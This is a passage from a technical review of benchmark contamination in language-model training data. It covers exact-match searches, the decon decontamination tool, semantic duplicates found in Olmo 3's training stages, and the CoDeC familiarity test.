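| SQuAD | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% |
| CoQA (reading test) | 8.0% | 18.4% | 7.4% |
| MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) | 0.6% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| GSM8K | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| SWE-bench | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| HumanEval | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HellaSwag | 0% | 0% | 0% |

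The other ten benchmarks had dirty rates of at most 0.8% in the Pile and 3.1% in DCLM-baseline. Sampling error alone makes the MMLU figure for DCLM-baseline uncertain by about three percentage points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so its 10% is three problems.

A corpus can still overlap with a test when its rate of dirty items is 0%. In DCLM-baseline, none of HellaSwag's items are dirty, but 34.1% are suspicious. For HumanEval, the result depends on the kind of corpus. Dolma's makers found over 90% of HumanEval in Dolma, which includes GitHub files as well as web pages, while DCLM-baseline consists of web pages.

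### Where the copies come from

The high rates for MMLU mostly reflect exam questions that were online before the benchmark existed. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, shows this most clearly. It dates from 2024, so the Pile can't contain it, yet 5.9% of its sampled items are dirty in the Pile. For MMLU itself, Xu and colleagues show a page of multiple-choice questions from a study website as an example.

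ARC's school science questions also circulate on the web, but ARC-Challenge's dirty rate is 23 times as high in DCLM-baseline as in the Pile, while MMLU's is only twice as high. Xu and colleagues attribute the generally higher rates in DCLM-baseline to its size and its selection of high-quality pages from a decade of crawls. DCLM-baseline has nearly 70 times as much text as the Pile's Common Crawl part, so it is more likely to include any particular quiz site. Its classifier also favours text that resembles questions and explanations. The search can't show how much each factor contributed.

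Some copies come from research papers and blogs that quote a benchmark. One OpenBookQA question asks what a red-tailed hawk is most likely to swoop down on, and the right answer is a gecko. The Pile includes a paper that prints the question as a statement with the gecko filled in, along with the fact that hawks eat lizards. Xu and colleagues found a blog post that quotes a sample GPQA question with permission.

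The SQuAD figures are harder to explain. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which the Pile includes in full, yet only 2.8% of SQuAD items are dirty in the Pile and another 1.6% are suspicious. Edits to Wikipedia between 2016 and 2020 should have left many passages partly matched. CoQA, which takes some of its passages from Wikipedia, is closer to that pattern, with 8% of items dirty and 38% suspicious.

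The SQuAD results would make more sense if the search had used SQuAD's questions, which are short and so tend to match either completely or not at all. In that case, the 40.1% in DCLM-baseline would point to copies of the dataset on the web rather than to Wikipedia passages, and the 2.8% in the Pile would greatly understate how many passages it shares with SQuAD.

### Changes from one crawl to the next

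Infini-gram mini's website, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, extends the results to June 2025. A few of its figures differ slightly from the paper's. For example, it lists MMLU at 28.4% in DCLM-baseline and GSM8K at 5.0% in the January snapshot.

| Benchmark | January | February | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.5% | 9.0% | 12.1% | 11.5% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
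| OpenBookQA | 14.6% | 30.2% | 13.2% | 13.4% | 13.2% | 12.2% |
| SQuAD | 2.7% | 33.0% | 10.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| GSM8K | 5.0% | 0.8% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 7.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 13.3% |

MMLU's rate is fairly steady, which is consistent with its questions being spread over many websites. GSM8K's rate jumps from 0.7% to 74.2% and then falls to 7.3%, which suggests that the May crawl included one or a few pages containing most of the test set. In the January snapshot, most of the GSM8K matches came from a derived dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

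Because of these jumps, a single snapshot is a poor guide to what a corpus built from many contains. If a corpus combines a hundred snapshots, one page in one of them can add a whole test set unless a filter removes it. Nemotron-CC v2.1 includes pages up to June 2025, so it probably draws on the May snapshot, but it is unknown whether the GSM8K pages passed NVIDIA's filters.

### How often the answer is there too

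Xu and colleagues checked whether the dirty items appeared with their answers. They searched for each item's rarest substring, retrieved the 400 characters on either side of a match, and had a language model, GPT-4o mini, sort the results.

| What the surrounding text contained | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and its exact answer | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
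| The question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| The question without its answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text that happened to match | 3.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

The published shares add up to slightly less than 100%. If MMLU followed the overall pattern, about 23% of its questions would be in DCLM-baseline with their exact answers.

The true shares of items that appear with their answers could be higher, because the model was given only one short excerpt for each item. The excerpt would miss an answer key at the bottom of a long quiz page, and another page might print the answer beside the question.

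The January snapshot has more questions without answers partly because of the dataset derived from GSM8K. Its solutions contain deliberate errors, added to test whether models could spot them, so the correct answers are missing. Chance matches mostly involve very short questions. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?", from CommonsenseQA, also occurs in unrelated dialogue.

### What this search leaves out

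The index covers neither Dolma nor Nemotron-CC. Evidence on Dolma comes from the Dolma team's own search, and evidence on Nemotron-CC comes from the sample of pages that Idahl and colleagues scanned. DCLM-baseline is still a useful comparison for Nemotron-CC, because its classifier was one of the three classifiers NVIDIA used.

The search also finds only exact matches. A different capital letter, an extra space or another kind of quotation mark is enough to stop a substring from matching. This matters especially for code, where a 50-character substring often includes a line break and indentation that text extraction may have changed.

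*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search that accepts words with similar meanings as well as exact matches. The paper lists 36 test items, from seven benchmarks, that this search marked as dirty and exact search did not. One of them is about the difference between direct and alternating current.

The length of text that must match also affects which contaminated items a search finds. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compares n-grams of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens. Lengths above 8 missed items on which models had gained from contamination. The 50-character measure used by Xu and colleagues, about eight or nine words, is close to the shortest of these lengths and is stricter about what counts as clean than the common 13-gram rule.

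### The decon tool

Developers who want to clean a corpus rather than measure it need to check every training document against a list of benchmarks. The Allen Institute for AI built the tool decon for this purpose and used it for Olmo 3.

The program first makes a list of all the n-grams in the benchmark items. It then goes through each training document in two phases, as *Olmo 3* describes:

1. It samples n-grams at regular intervals and checks whether any of them are on the list.
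2. When it finds one, it extends the match in both directions to see how much of the test item the document contains.

Sampling saves time and misses few copies. If the program samples consecutive, non-overlapping runs of five tokens, any copied stretch of at least nine tokens must include a complete sampled run. The second phase then scores the documents, and the developers remove those above a chosen threshold.

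The first version missed overlap with two reading tests: SQuAD, because of an error in preparing the data, and DROP, because its questions are short and refer to a long passage. The developers now compare the question, the answer and the passage separately. They give the most weight to the question, and use a matching answer or passage as extra evidence when the question is short or has been edited. For multiple-choice tests, they match the full text of the answer, since a letter such as "B" is no evidence of copying.

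The documentation for Ai2's *Decon* gives the example of a physics question about a lens with one silvered face. The training document is a long run of physics problems, one of which matches the question word for word. The excerpt shown doesn't include the correct answer. The example has no capitals or punctuation, so decon apparently ignores both, unlike Infini-gram mini. In a sample run on 5.16 million web documents, which took under four minutes, decon found 7,699 matches in 1,851 documents. SciQ, a test of science questions, matched the most documents, followed by MMLU.

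### Few documents, many test items

Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, used decon to check about 62 million documents from their own web corpus against nine benchmarks. They found matches in 243 documents (0.0004%) and called this negligible, but those documents matched 517 test items. For MMLU, 117 documents matched 322 items, which is about 2% of the benchmark if these are all different questions.

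The share of documents that match test questions is a misleading measure because a corpus has so many more documents than a benchmark has questions. If each of MMLU's 15,908 questions appeared on a separate page, the entire benchmark would take up only 0.026% of 62 million documents. A quiz page or dataset file can also contain many questions, so a single file could contaminate an entire benchmark. In the *FLUX* results, nine documents matched 34 CommonsenseQA items.

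In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) count both the documents and the test problems that overlap in a comparison of GSM8K with a corpus of 346 million documents. They flagged 230 documents, or less than 0.0001% of the corpus. They also removed every test problem that shared a 13-gram with the corpus, which was 84 of 1,319, or 6.4%. The two percentages aren't exactly comparable, because a document needed three matching n-grams to be flagged and a test problem needed only one to be removed.

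HumanEval, by contrast, has just 164 problems, but over 341,000 documents matched it. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to common pieces of code in The Stack, the GitHub collection that Dolma also used. A few test items with ordinary wording can therefore produce a high number of matching documents.

The measured overlap also depends heavily on what counts as a match. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that 0.13% of 630 million documents from DCLM (about 820,000) share at least one 13-gram with a set of benchmarks, over 300 times the rate in *FLUX*. The corpora and benchmarks differ, but much of the gap is probably because *The Lexical Imprint* counts a single shared 13-gram as a match, while decon requires a high score.

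The useful figures for judging a benchmark score are the share of test items found in the corpus and how many of those appear with their answers. The share of documents that contain test items is mainly useful to developers for estimating how much training text decontamination would remove, which is almost always very little.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a search of all the models' pretraining data for 208 benchmarks, far more than the other scans covered. The developers used decon but required a match of eight tokens for questions instead of the default five. Rare n-grams counted for more than common ones, and short items had to match more closely than long ones. The developers removed whole documents that scored at least 0.85. Most of the matches in those documents were near-exact copies,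 with about 87% scoring 0.95 or higher.

The developers removed 88,625 documents with 197,149 matches, each a pairing of one document with one test item. In 35 of the 37 datasets with any match, at most 0.01% of documents had one. MMLU and MMLU-Pro accounted for 84.6% of the matches. MMLU alone had 117,227, an average of more than seven per question, so some questions must match many documents. GSM8K had 5,218 matches in 966 documents, or more than five per document. The developers found no matches for GPQA's hardest subset or the 2025 AIME.

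They searched for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results. Anyone who trains on the released data and tests on one of the other 190 would have to run the search again.

The training data also includes web pages from Nemotron-CC, but the report doesn't list their matches separately. The data also includes the translated question-and-answer pairs from Nemotron-CC v2, which are in nine languages. The developers acknowledge that their search can't find reworded or translated test items, so it offers little assurance about these pairs.

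## Reworded test questions in the training data of Olmo 3

A search for shared text misses questions that have been paraphrased, translated, or given new names and objects. This invented problem contains 21 pairs of neighbouring words (2-grams): *Maria has 12 apples. She gives 5 to her brother and then picks 3 more. How many apples does Maria have now?* The table compares it with three other versions that need the same calculation.

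| Version | Text | Shared 2-grams | Longest shared run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | After handing her brother 5 of her 12 apples, Maria picked another 3. What is her total now? | 2 | 2 words |
| Translation | Maria a 12 pommes. Elle en donne 5 à son frère, puis en cueille 3 autres. Combien de pommes a-t-elle maintenant ? | 0 | 1 word |
| New names | Tom has 12 marbles. He gives 5 to his sister and then finds 3 more. How many marbles does Tom have now? | 8 | 4 words |

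None of the three shares a run of five words with the original, so a 13-gram filter would miss them all, and so would much stricter filters. A filter that matched runs as short as "3 more. How many" would flag huge numbers of unrelated arithmetic problems.

Developers still rely mainly on this kind of filter. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues compared what nine model reports, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, disclose about decontamination. Every method the reports name compares strings of text, though the Gemini 2.5 report also mentions a check for similar meaning without describing it.

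### Earlier searches for reworded questions and solutions

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, measured how much a model can gain from test questions that a text search doesn't find. They had a language model reword the items of three benchmarks until an n-gram check no longer flagged them, then trained small models on the reworded items. Llama 2 13B rose from 54.8 to 85.9 on MMLU and from 28.7 to 95.3 on GSM8K. Trained on MMLU questions translated into Chinese, it still scored 80.9 on the English test. On HumanEval, CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0 to 81.1, above GPT-4's 67.0. The MMLU models were trained on the reworded test 16 times over, so these scores are closer to an upper limit than to the effect of a few rewordings among billions of web pages.

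To find rewordings in real datasets, the team used embeddings to pick the training texts closest to each test item, then asked GPT-4 whether each one posed the same problem. The second step was needed because a similarity threshold low enough to catch reworded sociology questions also flagged many unrelated algebra questions. The team found rewordings of 31 of HumanEval's 164 problems in a small part of The Stack, and of 21 in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 examples written by a language model. Even MATH's official training set contained rewordings of 79 of the benchmark's 5,000 test problems.

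Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched for solutions instead of questions. They compared each benchmark's reference programs with the Pile's GitHub files and with Python files from The Stack, using two similarity scores. One measured similarity in spelling, and the other came from a plagiarism detector that compares the structure of programs and ignores variable names. They counted a solution as seen if either score was 100 out of 100.

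| Benchmark | Solutions seen in the Pile | Solutions seen in The Stack |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 12.2% | 18.9% |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 3.6% | 20.8% |

The Pile's matches are similar older code, since it predates both benchmarks.

StarCoderBase, which was trained on The Stack, solved 71.2% of the MBPP problems whose solutions are in that corpus and 33.8% of the others. Easy problems tend to have common solutions, which could also explain the gap. Riddell and colleagues checked this with CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the Pile. It solved 19.6% of MBPP overall but only 11.5% of the problems whose solutions are in The Stack, so those problems don't seem to be easier. The check doesn't work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 solutions found in the Pile are also in The Stack.

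Comparing structure also produces false positives. A program that counts the numbers less than or equal to zero got a similarity score of 100 against MBPP's solution for counting positive numbers. Seeing a solution in training also doesn't always help a model solve the problem. StarCoderBase failed a problem that asks for the closest number smaller than *n*, although code similar to the solution, *n* − 1, appeared at least ten times in its training text. A model is unlikely to associate such a simple line with that question.

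### The search of Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched far more text than Yang did, using a similar two-step method. They chose Olmo 3 because its developers released the data from every stage of training.

| Stage | Training data | Share searched |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Dolma 3, mostly web pages | 1% |
| Midtraining | Selected text and task data | 1% |
| Supervised finetuning | 2 million prompts with answers to imitate | All |
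| Preference training | 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers | All |
| Reinforcement learning | 169,000 prompts, with rewards for good answers | All |

The last three stages finetune the base model into a chat model called Olmo 3 Instruct. For the two 1% samples, the team took text from each source in proportion to its size.

The researchers computed embeddings for the training texts and the test items. For MBPP and CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems, they examined 100 candidates per item from each dataset. These were either the 100 most similar texts or a random 100 from the most similar 0.1%. The language model Gemini 3 Flash labelled thousands of pairs, and they trained two smaller models on its labels to help judge the rest. A pair counted as a duplicate if both texts posed the same problem, or if solving the training problem would also solve the test problem.

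| Benchmark | Items | Items with a duplicate | Where the duplicates were |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 257 | 100%, semantic | Every stage |
| CodeForces | 468 | 77.5%, mostly semantic | Every stage, especially pretraining, supervised finetuning and preference training |
| ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles) | 1,000 | 49.5%, exact | Reinforcement learning |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 250 | None found | |

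The shares for MBPP and CodeForces combine pretraining and finetuning data, so the share of items with a duplicate in the pretraining text alone could be lower. The shares also depend on how many candidates the team examined. When it examined only the text most similar to each item, the share was 90% for MBPP and 28.4% for CodeForces.

The ZebraLogic result is ordinary contamination, which a text search should catch. The copies include the solutions. Olmo 3's developers report that the model scored 18% on ZebraLogic after supervised finetuning, 28.4% after preference training and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the last rise. They may well have contributed, but the score rose more than twice as much during preference training, and the data for that stage contained no copies.

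### How reliable the judge was

The team labelled a sample of pairs by hand and ran Gemini on each pair ten times. Gemini's answers were fairly consistent from run to run, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.78 for CodeForces and 0.90 for MBPP, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. When the test problem was a special case of the training problem, Gemini missed the duplicate 30% of the time for CodeForces and 17% for MBPP. The team therefore concludes that its figures are, if anything, too low.

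But most CodeForces candidates aren't duplicates, so even a low rate of false positives matters. In a validation test, the smaller model trained to judge CodeForces pairs wrongly flagged 3 of 384 non-duplicates, or 0.8%. If such errors are independent, a problem with 100 candidates and no real duplicate has a chance of

1 − (1 − 3/384)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 54%

of getting at least one false flag. The team put flagged pairs through a second check, which should remove many of these errors, so the 77.5% depends heavily on how well that check worked.

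The MBPP result is more reliable. Gemini wrongly flagged 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs as duplicates, which would produce about five false flags among 100 candidates. In the random samples from the most similar 0.1%, it flagged an average of 40 in 100.

### What a 1% sample can show

A small sample is good evidence that duplicates exist, because searching the other 99% of the text could only raise the share of items with at least one. It is much weaker evidence that they don't exist. If the full text contains *n* duplicates of an item, scattered at random, the chance of finding at least one in a 1% sample is

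1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The chance that the sample includes at least one duplicate is about 10% if the pretraining text contains ten, and it takes 69 to reach 50%. The team concludes that Olmo 3's data contain no duplicates of MuSR. This is well supported for the finetuning data, which they searched in full, but the pretraining text could contain dozens of duplicates of a MuSR story without any appearing in the sample.

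The sample also makes it hard to compare training stages. The full pretraining text should contain roughly 100 times as many duplicates as the sample, but they are spread across trillions of tokens. A duplicate in the finetuning data is one of far fewer examples, and the model sees it near the end of training, usually with an answer in the format a test requires.

### Training on duplicates

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and then tested it on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers. The team made semantic duplicates in a different way for each test:

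- For MuSR, they generated new stories from the logic behind the original mystery.
- For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced categories, for example turning colours into shapes.
- For MBPP, they reworded the tasks and wrote different programs to solve them.

The team also trained on texts from Olmo 3's own data that had similar embeddings to the test items but weren't selected as duplicates. Where a cell in the table has two numbers, the first is the score on the half used for training and the second on the other half. If the team tried several variants, the table gives the best one.

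| Extra training | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 87.5 / 87.9 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| Texts with similar embeddings | 68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates helped as much as exact ones, raising scores on both halves by more than 20 points. On ZebraLogic they hardly helped, and a version that combined all three changes lowered the score to 28. On MBPP, semantic duplicates helped moderately and by similar amounts on both halves, whereas exact copies helped mostly with the copied problems.

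The team also tested each model on a different benchmark in a related field. Training on MuSR duplicates left scores on TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles, within 1.5 points of the original 28.3. Scores on ARC-Challenge didn't change much after training on ZebraLogic, but ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, so it is a weak test of whether training on logic puzzles helps elsewhere. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, however, raised the score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3 to 67.0, a bigger gain than on MBPP itself. The team calls the general pattern "shallow generalization", meaning improvement that stays within one benchmark, which fits the MuSR result but not the programming one.

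The MuSR gain also depended on which model wrote the worked answers. In a shorter run with exact duplicates, Olmo 3 scored 87.1 with answers from Opus 4.5, which itself scores 91.6, and 82.5 with answers from GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0. Olmo 3 was apparently learning from a stronger model how to work through a murder mystery, and newly invented mysteries might have worked just as well.

In a second experiment, the team tried to use a realistic amount of contamination. They started with base models and 10,000 ordinary finetuning examples. They then replaced 5% of the examples with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR problems, four for each problem. These are the scores after ten passes through the data, again with the half used for training first:

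| Model | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 52.5 / 51.0 | 69.4 / 62.4 | 75.5 / 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.4 / 59.0 | 73.6 / 68.9 | 99.2 / 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 62.3 / 63.3 | 77.6 / 74.7 | 100.0 / 75.0 |

Training on semantic duplicates instead of clean data raised scores by 13 to 17 points on the duplicated problems and by 10 to 11 points on the others. Most of the gain therefore can't come from remembering particular problems. Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives 50%. Olmo 3 scored about that before this training, so it may have learned partly how to do the task.

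The share of duplicates in the experiment's training data was probably unrealistically high. The team based it on MBPP, where 40% of the most similar 0.1% of texts were duplicates, or 4 in 10,000 training texts for each problem. At that rate, the roughly 350 million texts they searched would contain about 140,000 duplicates of every MBPP problem, but they report between tens and one hundred in their appendix. MBPP's tasks are also far more common than MuSR's long mysteries, which had no known duplicates. The results also depended heavily on the number of passes over the training data. After five passes, semantic duplicates had improved only Qwen3.5's scores on the problems they duplicated, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 scored about the same as with clean data.

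### Leakage or practice

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) proposes a very broad definition of contamination that includes any training text close enough in meaning to a test question to point a model to the right answer. This definition would count a good textbook as contamination for every exam on its subject. A narrower definition would include only text that gives away the answer to a particular question. All three versions of Maria's problem meet the narrower definition, because the answer is 10 in each.

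Yang and colleagues found a case in GSM8K that falls between the two definitions. In a test problem, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. A training problem has the same structure, but Diane is 16 and the relationships hold when she turns 30. Both ask for the sum of the other two people's current ages, which is 50 in Emil's case and 47 in Diane's. A model would get Emil's problem right if it had learned the steps from Diane's, but not if it had only memorised the answer. Yang and colleagues left open whether this counts as contamination. Under the narrower definition, the training problem is practice, though it is unusually close to the test problem.

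For programming problems the line is harder to draw, because the answer is itself a method. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 2,350 of the duplicates they found by form:

| Relation of training text to test problem | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost word for word the same | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| In another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
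| Opposite problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Only the first three rows cover pairs that are the same problem in another form. They make up 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. For CodeForces that is about 312 pairs, so at most two thirds of the 468 problems have a duplicate in this stricter sense. The real share is probably much lower, since some problems will have several duplicates.

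Many of the other rows contain ordinary programming exercises. One MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its match in the finetuning data is a standard exercise, finding the largest sum of any stretch of a list. To turn the first problem into the second, a programmer has to notice that each 0 can count as +1 and each 1 as −1. Another MBPP problem is to compute the volume of a sphere, and its match in the pretraining text is a short C function that makes a rounding mistake and returns a volume a quarter too small. Any large corpus will contain the formula for a sphere many times, so this match hardly counts as contamination.

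The team's main argument is that practice can make a score misleading even without leaked answers. If training adds 20 points on MuSR and none on TrueDetective, the higher MuSR score is poor evidence of better detective reasoning in general.

Developers can look for both problems by holding back some tests during development. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, an account by one of the model's developers, says that they used HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench to guide their work on programming and held back other tests. A large gap between scores on the two groups would suggest that they had tuned the model too closely to the first. However, even new questions can resemble ones already online. In *Estimating the effect of semantic duplicates of test data*, a grant proposal, Leech points out that at least 3 of 15 questions on the 2025 AIME had close variants online when students sat the exam.

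How much this matters depends on what the score is used for. Someone who wants a model to write routine Python has no reason to object if it was trained on similar tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably try to cover every common task in training, but want them to say so openly. They doubt that even very wide coverage would equal the ability to handle new kinds of problem. They also warn against treating their results as proof that recent progress is an illusion, since they think benchmark gains reflect both real improvement and familiarity.

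## Unseen datasets that resemble the training text

A model can be familiar with a dataset that resembles its training text, such as a new set of school word problems, even though no search of that text would find any of the items. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to measure this familiarity in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025). They compare it to preparing for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone who has worked through every past paper knows that all the stated assumptions will be needed and that the claim to be proved is true. One more past problem would tell them little, but it would help a good mathematician who had never seen any. The team's method, CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), checks whether an extra example from a dataset helps a language model in the same way.

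### How CoDeC works

CoDeC needs the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of a text, but not the model's training data. For each sample *x* in a dataset, the tester does the following:

1. Measure the model's average log-probability per token on *x* alone.
2. Put another random sample from the same dataset in front of *x*, and measure the average for *x* again.
3. Subtract the first average from the second to get Δ(*x*), which is negative if the model has become less confident.

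The score of a dataset *D* with *N* samples is the share of samples for which confidence fell:

*S*(*D*) = (1/*N*) × Σ 𝟏[Δ(*x*ᵢ) < 0],

where 𝟏[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Here is an invented dataset of five samples:

| Sample | Alone | After another sample | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.31 | −2.10 | +0.21 |
| 2 | −1.80 | −1.86 | −0.06 |
| 3 | −2.95 | −2.60 | +0.35 |
| 4 | −2.04 | −1.97 | +0.07 |
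| 5 | −1.52 | −1.70 | −0.18 |

Confidence fell for two of the five samples, so the score is 40%. Only the sign of each change counts, so the large gain on sample 3 has the same weight as the small gain on sample 4. This makes it easier to compare models whose probabilities vary on different scales.

Zawalski and colleagues used 1,000 samples per dataset where they could, and cut books and other continuous texts into 600-character pieces. They left out the first ten tokens of *x*, where the sudden change of text disrupts the model's predictions, and averaged Δ over five random choices of context. About 100 samples were enough for a stable score.

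### Why context helps on new text and hinders on familiar text

In one example, the team put a GSM8K problem about ticket prices at a ball game before another about the number of boys and girls in a class. They gave both to Pythia 1.4B, which was trained on the Pile, a corpus older than GSM8K. The problems have unrelated topics but similar structures, and the model's confidence rose for most of the words. The team then tried two physics abstracts from the Pile's ArXiv part, one about trapping ultracold atoms and the other about a single trapped ion. These are much closer in subject, but the model's confidence fell for nearly every word.

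Context raises a model's confidence by showing the style, vocabulary and layout of what follows, but it also distracts the model because it is a different text. When Zawalski and colleagues took the context from an unrelated dataset, confidence usually fell. If a model has already learned a dataset's style, an example helps little, so the distraction can outweigh the benefit. The researchers add that familiar context may trigger memorised word sequences that conflict with the target text.

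They looked for this in the attention patterns of Pythia 410M, which show how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. Before training on GSM8K, the model drew on many words of the current problem and some of the preceding one. After two passes through the dataset, it relied on a few informative words in the current problem and almost ignored the preceding one. This is a better explanation of why context stops helping than of why it does harm. They have no proof that the method must work, and list theoretical guarantees as future work.

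### The test on models trained on the three corpora

To check the method, the team needed models with known training data. They used 13 models with 410 million to 56 billion parameters: Pythia, GPT-Neo and RWKV-4 for the Pile, OLMo for Dolma, and Nemotron-H and Nemotron v2 for Nemotron-CC. The seen datasets were samples of each model's training text, such as Wikipedia, GitHub code and Common Crawl pages. The unseen ones were benchmarks released after the corpus, three books, news, product reviews, a website about the war in Ukraine, and some of the team's own files, including a meeting transcript and a computer's system log.

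The team summarised the results with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen seen dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. If two seen datasets score 95 and 70 and two unseen ones score 75 and 20, the seen dataset scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 75%.

For comparison, they ran three older membership tests, which try to tell from a model's loss whether it trained on a text:

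- Vanilla loss assumes that a model predicts its training text better than other text.
- Min-K% looks only at the least probable tokens, because a text the model has trained on should contain few big surprises.
- The Zlib ratio adjusts the loss for how well an ordinary compression program shrinks the text, so that simple text doesn't pass for familiar text.

| Models | CoDeC | Vanilla loss | Min-K% | Zlib ratio |
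|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the Pile (8) | 99.6–100% | 75.0–77.3% | 75.4–83.5% | 90.8–92.7% |
| OLMo (2) | 100% | 64.8–65.6% | 71.9–72.7% | 78.1–80.5% |
| Nemotron (3) | 100% | 80.0–83.7% | 73.3–97.6% | 88.0–98.2% |
| All together | 99.9% | 75.7% | 78.5% | 89.6% |

Nearly all seen datasets scored above 80% on CoDeC and nearly all unseen ones below 60%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores between 60% and 80% as ambiguous. The 99.9% AUC measures how well CoDeC separates whole datasets. CoDeC may be much less accurate on individual texts, because a weak tendency in each text is enough to separate two datasets of a thousand texts.

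The team also followed OLMo 7B through its training. The untrained model scored about 50% on every dataset, the score that random changes would give. The scores then fell as the model learned to use context. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, out of 477,000, they rose sharply for the datasets in Dolma and settled at lower levels for the others. The model had completed only 2% of its training steps by then, so it had trained on little of any source. It had apparently become familiar with each source as a whole well before it could have memorised most of the documents.

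### A memoir, product reviews and news

Three of the unseen datasets scored highest with the models trained on the Pile, at up to about 60%: the book *Colonial Memories*, Amazon product reviews, and news articles from around the world. Project Gutenberg added the book after April 2025, more than four years after the Pile's release. Zawalski and colleagues attribute the book's score to the many other books in the Pile from Gutenberg and Books3, and the scores of the reviews and news articles to the large amount of similar text on the web.

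This is plausible, but a dataset can also score high because its items have little to do with one another. Reading a review of headphones, for example, gives almost no help in predicting a review of cat food. To show how strong this effect can be, the team mixed four unseen sources: GSM8K problems, the system log, the meeting transcript and IFEval, a test of following instructions. Each source scored below 20% on its own, but the mixture scored between 37% and 57%, depending on the model. A score near 60% is therefore weak evidence of resemblance by itself. The team also used embeddings to measure how varied each dataset was, and found that variety accounted for only part of the differences in score.

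A further difficulty is that the other two Gutenberg books, a boys' adventure story set on the Mississippi and *The Corbin Necklace*, come from the same library as *Colonial Memories* but weren't among the top scorers. The same names and places recur in a story, so one excerpt may help a model predict the next, whereas a memoir may change subject more often. If so, the score for *Colonial Memories* depends on its structure as well as on its resemblance to the Pile.

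These datasets may not be entirely unseen either. Gutenberg mostly publishes works that are out of copyright, so *Colonial Memories* is probably far older than its Gutenberg edition, and another site may have posted the text earlier. The Amazon collection dates from 2023, before the last snapshots in Nemotron-CC, and shops keep reviews online for years, so those snapshots may include some of the same reviews.

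### Training on part of a benchmark

To study resemblance more directly, the team further trained Pythia on some MMLU questions and measured its familiarity with the rest. The familiarity score rose to a high level on the remaining questions, and stayed high when the test used only a random quarter of each question's text. Training on reworded MMLU questions also raised the score on the originals. Scores rose slightly for GPQA and GSM8K, which are also question sets, and didn't change for Gutenberg books.

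Differences between old and new text, or between books and benchmarks, can't explain this result, because the seen and unseen questions come from the same benchmark. Similar experiments with ten datasets and four models, including Alibaba's Qwen3, raised every score above 90%. Training affects what CoDeC measures, and the effect extends to unseen items of the same kind.

Another of the team's findings seems to contradict this. GSM8K's training and test problems are of the same type, so the test problems should also be familiar to a model that has learned the training problems well. In the 2026 version of the study, Zawalski and colleagues report scores of 100% on the training problems and 27% on the test problems for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Alibaba had deliberately trained the model on the training problems and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the test problems. The team takes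 the gap as confirmation that the removal worked.

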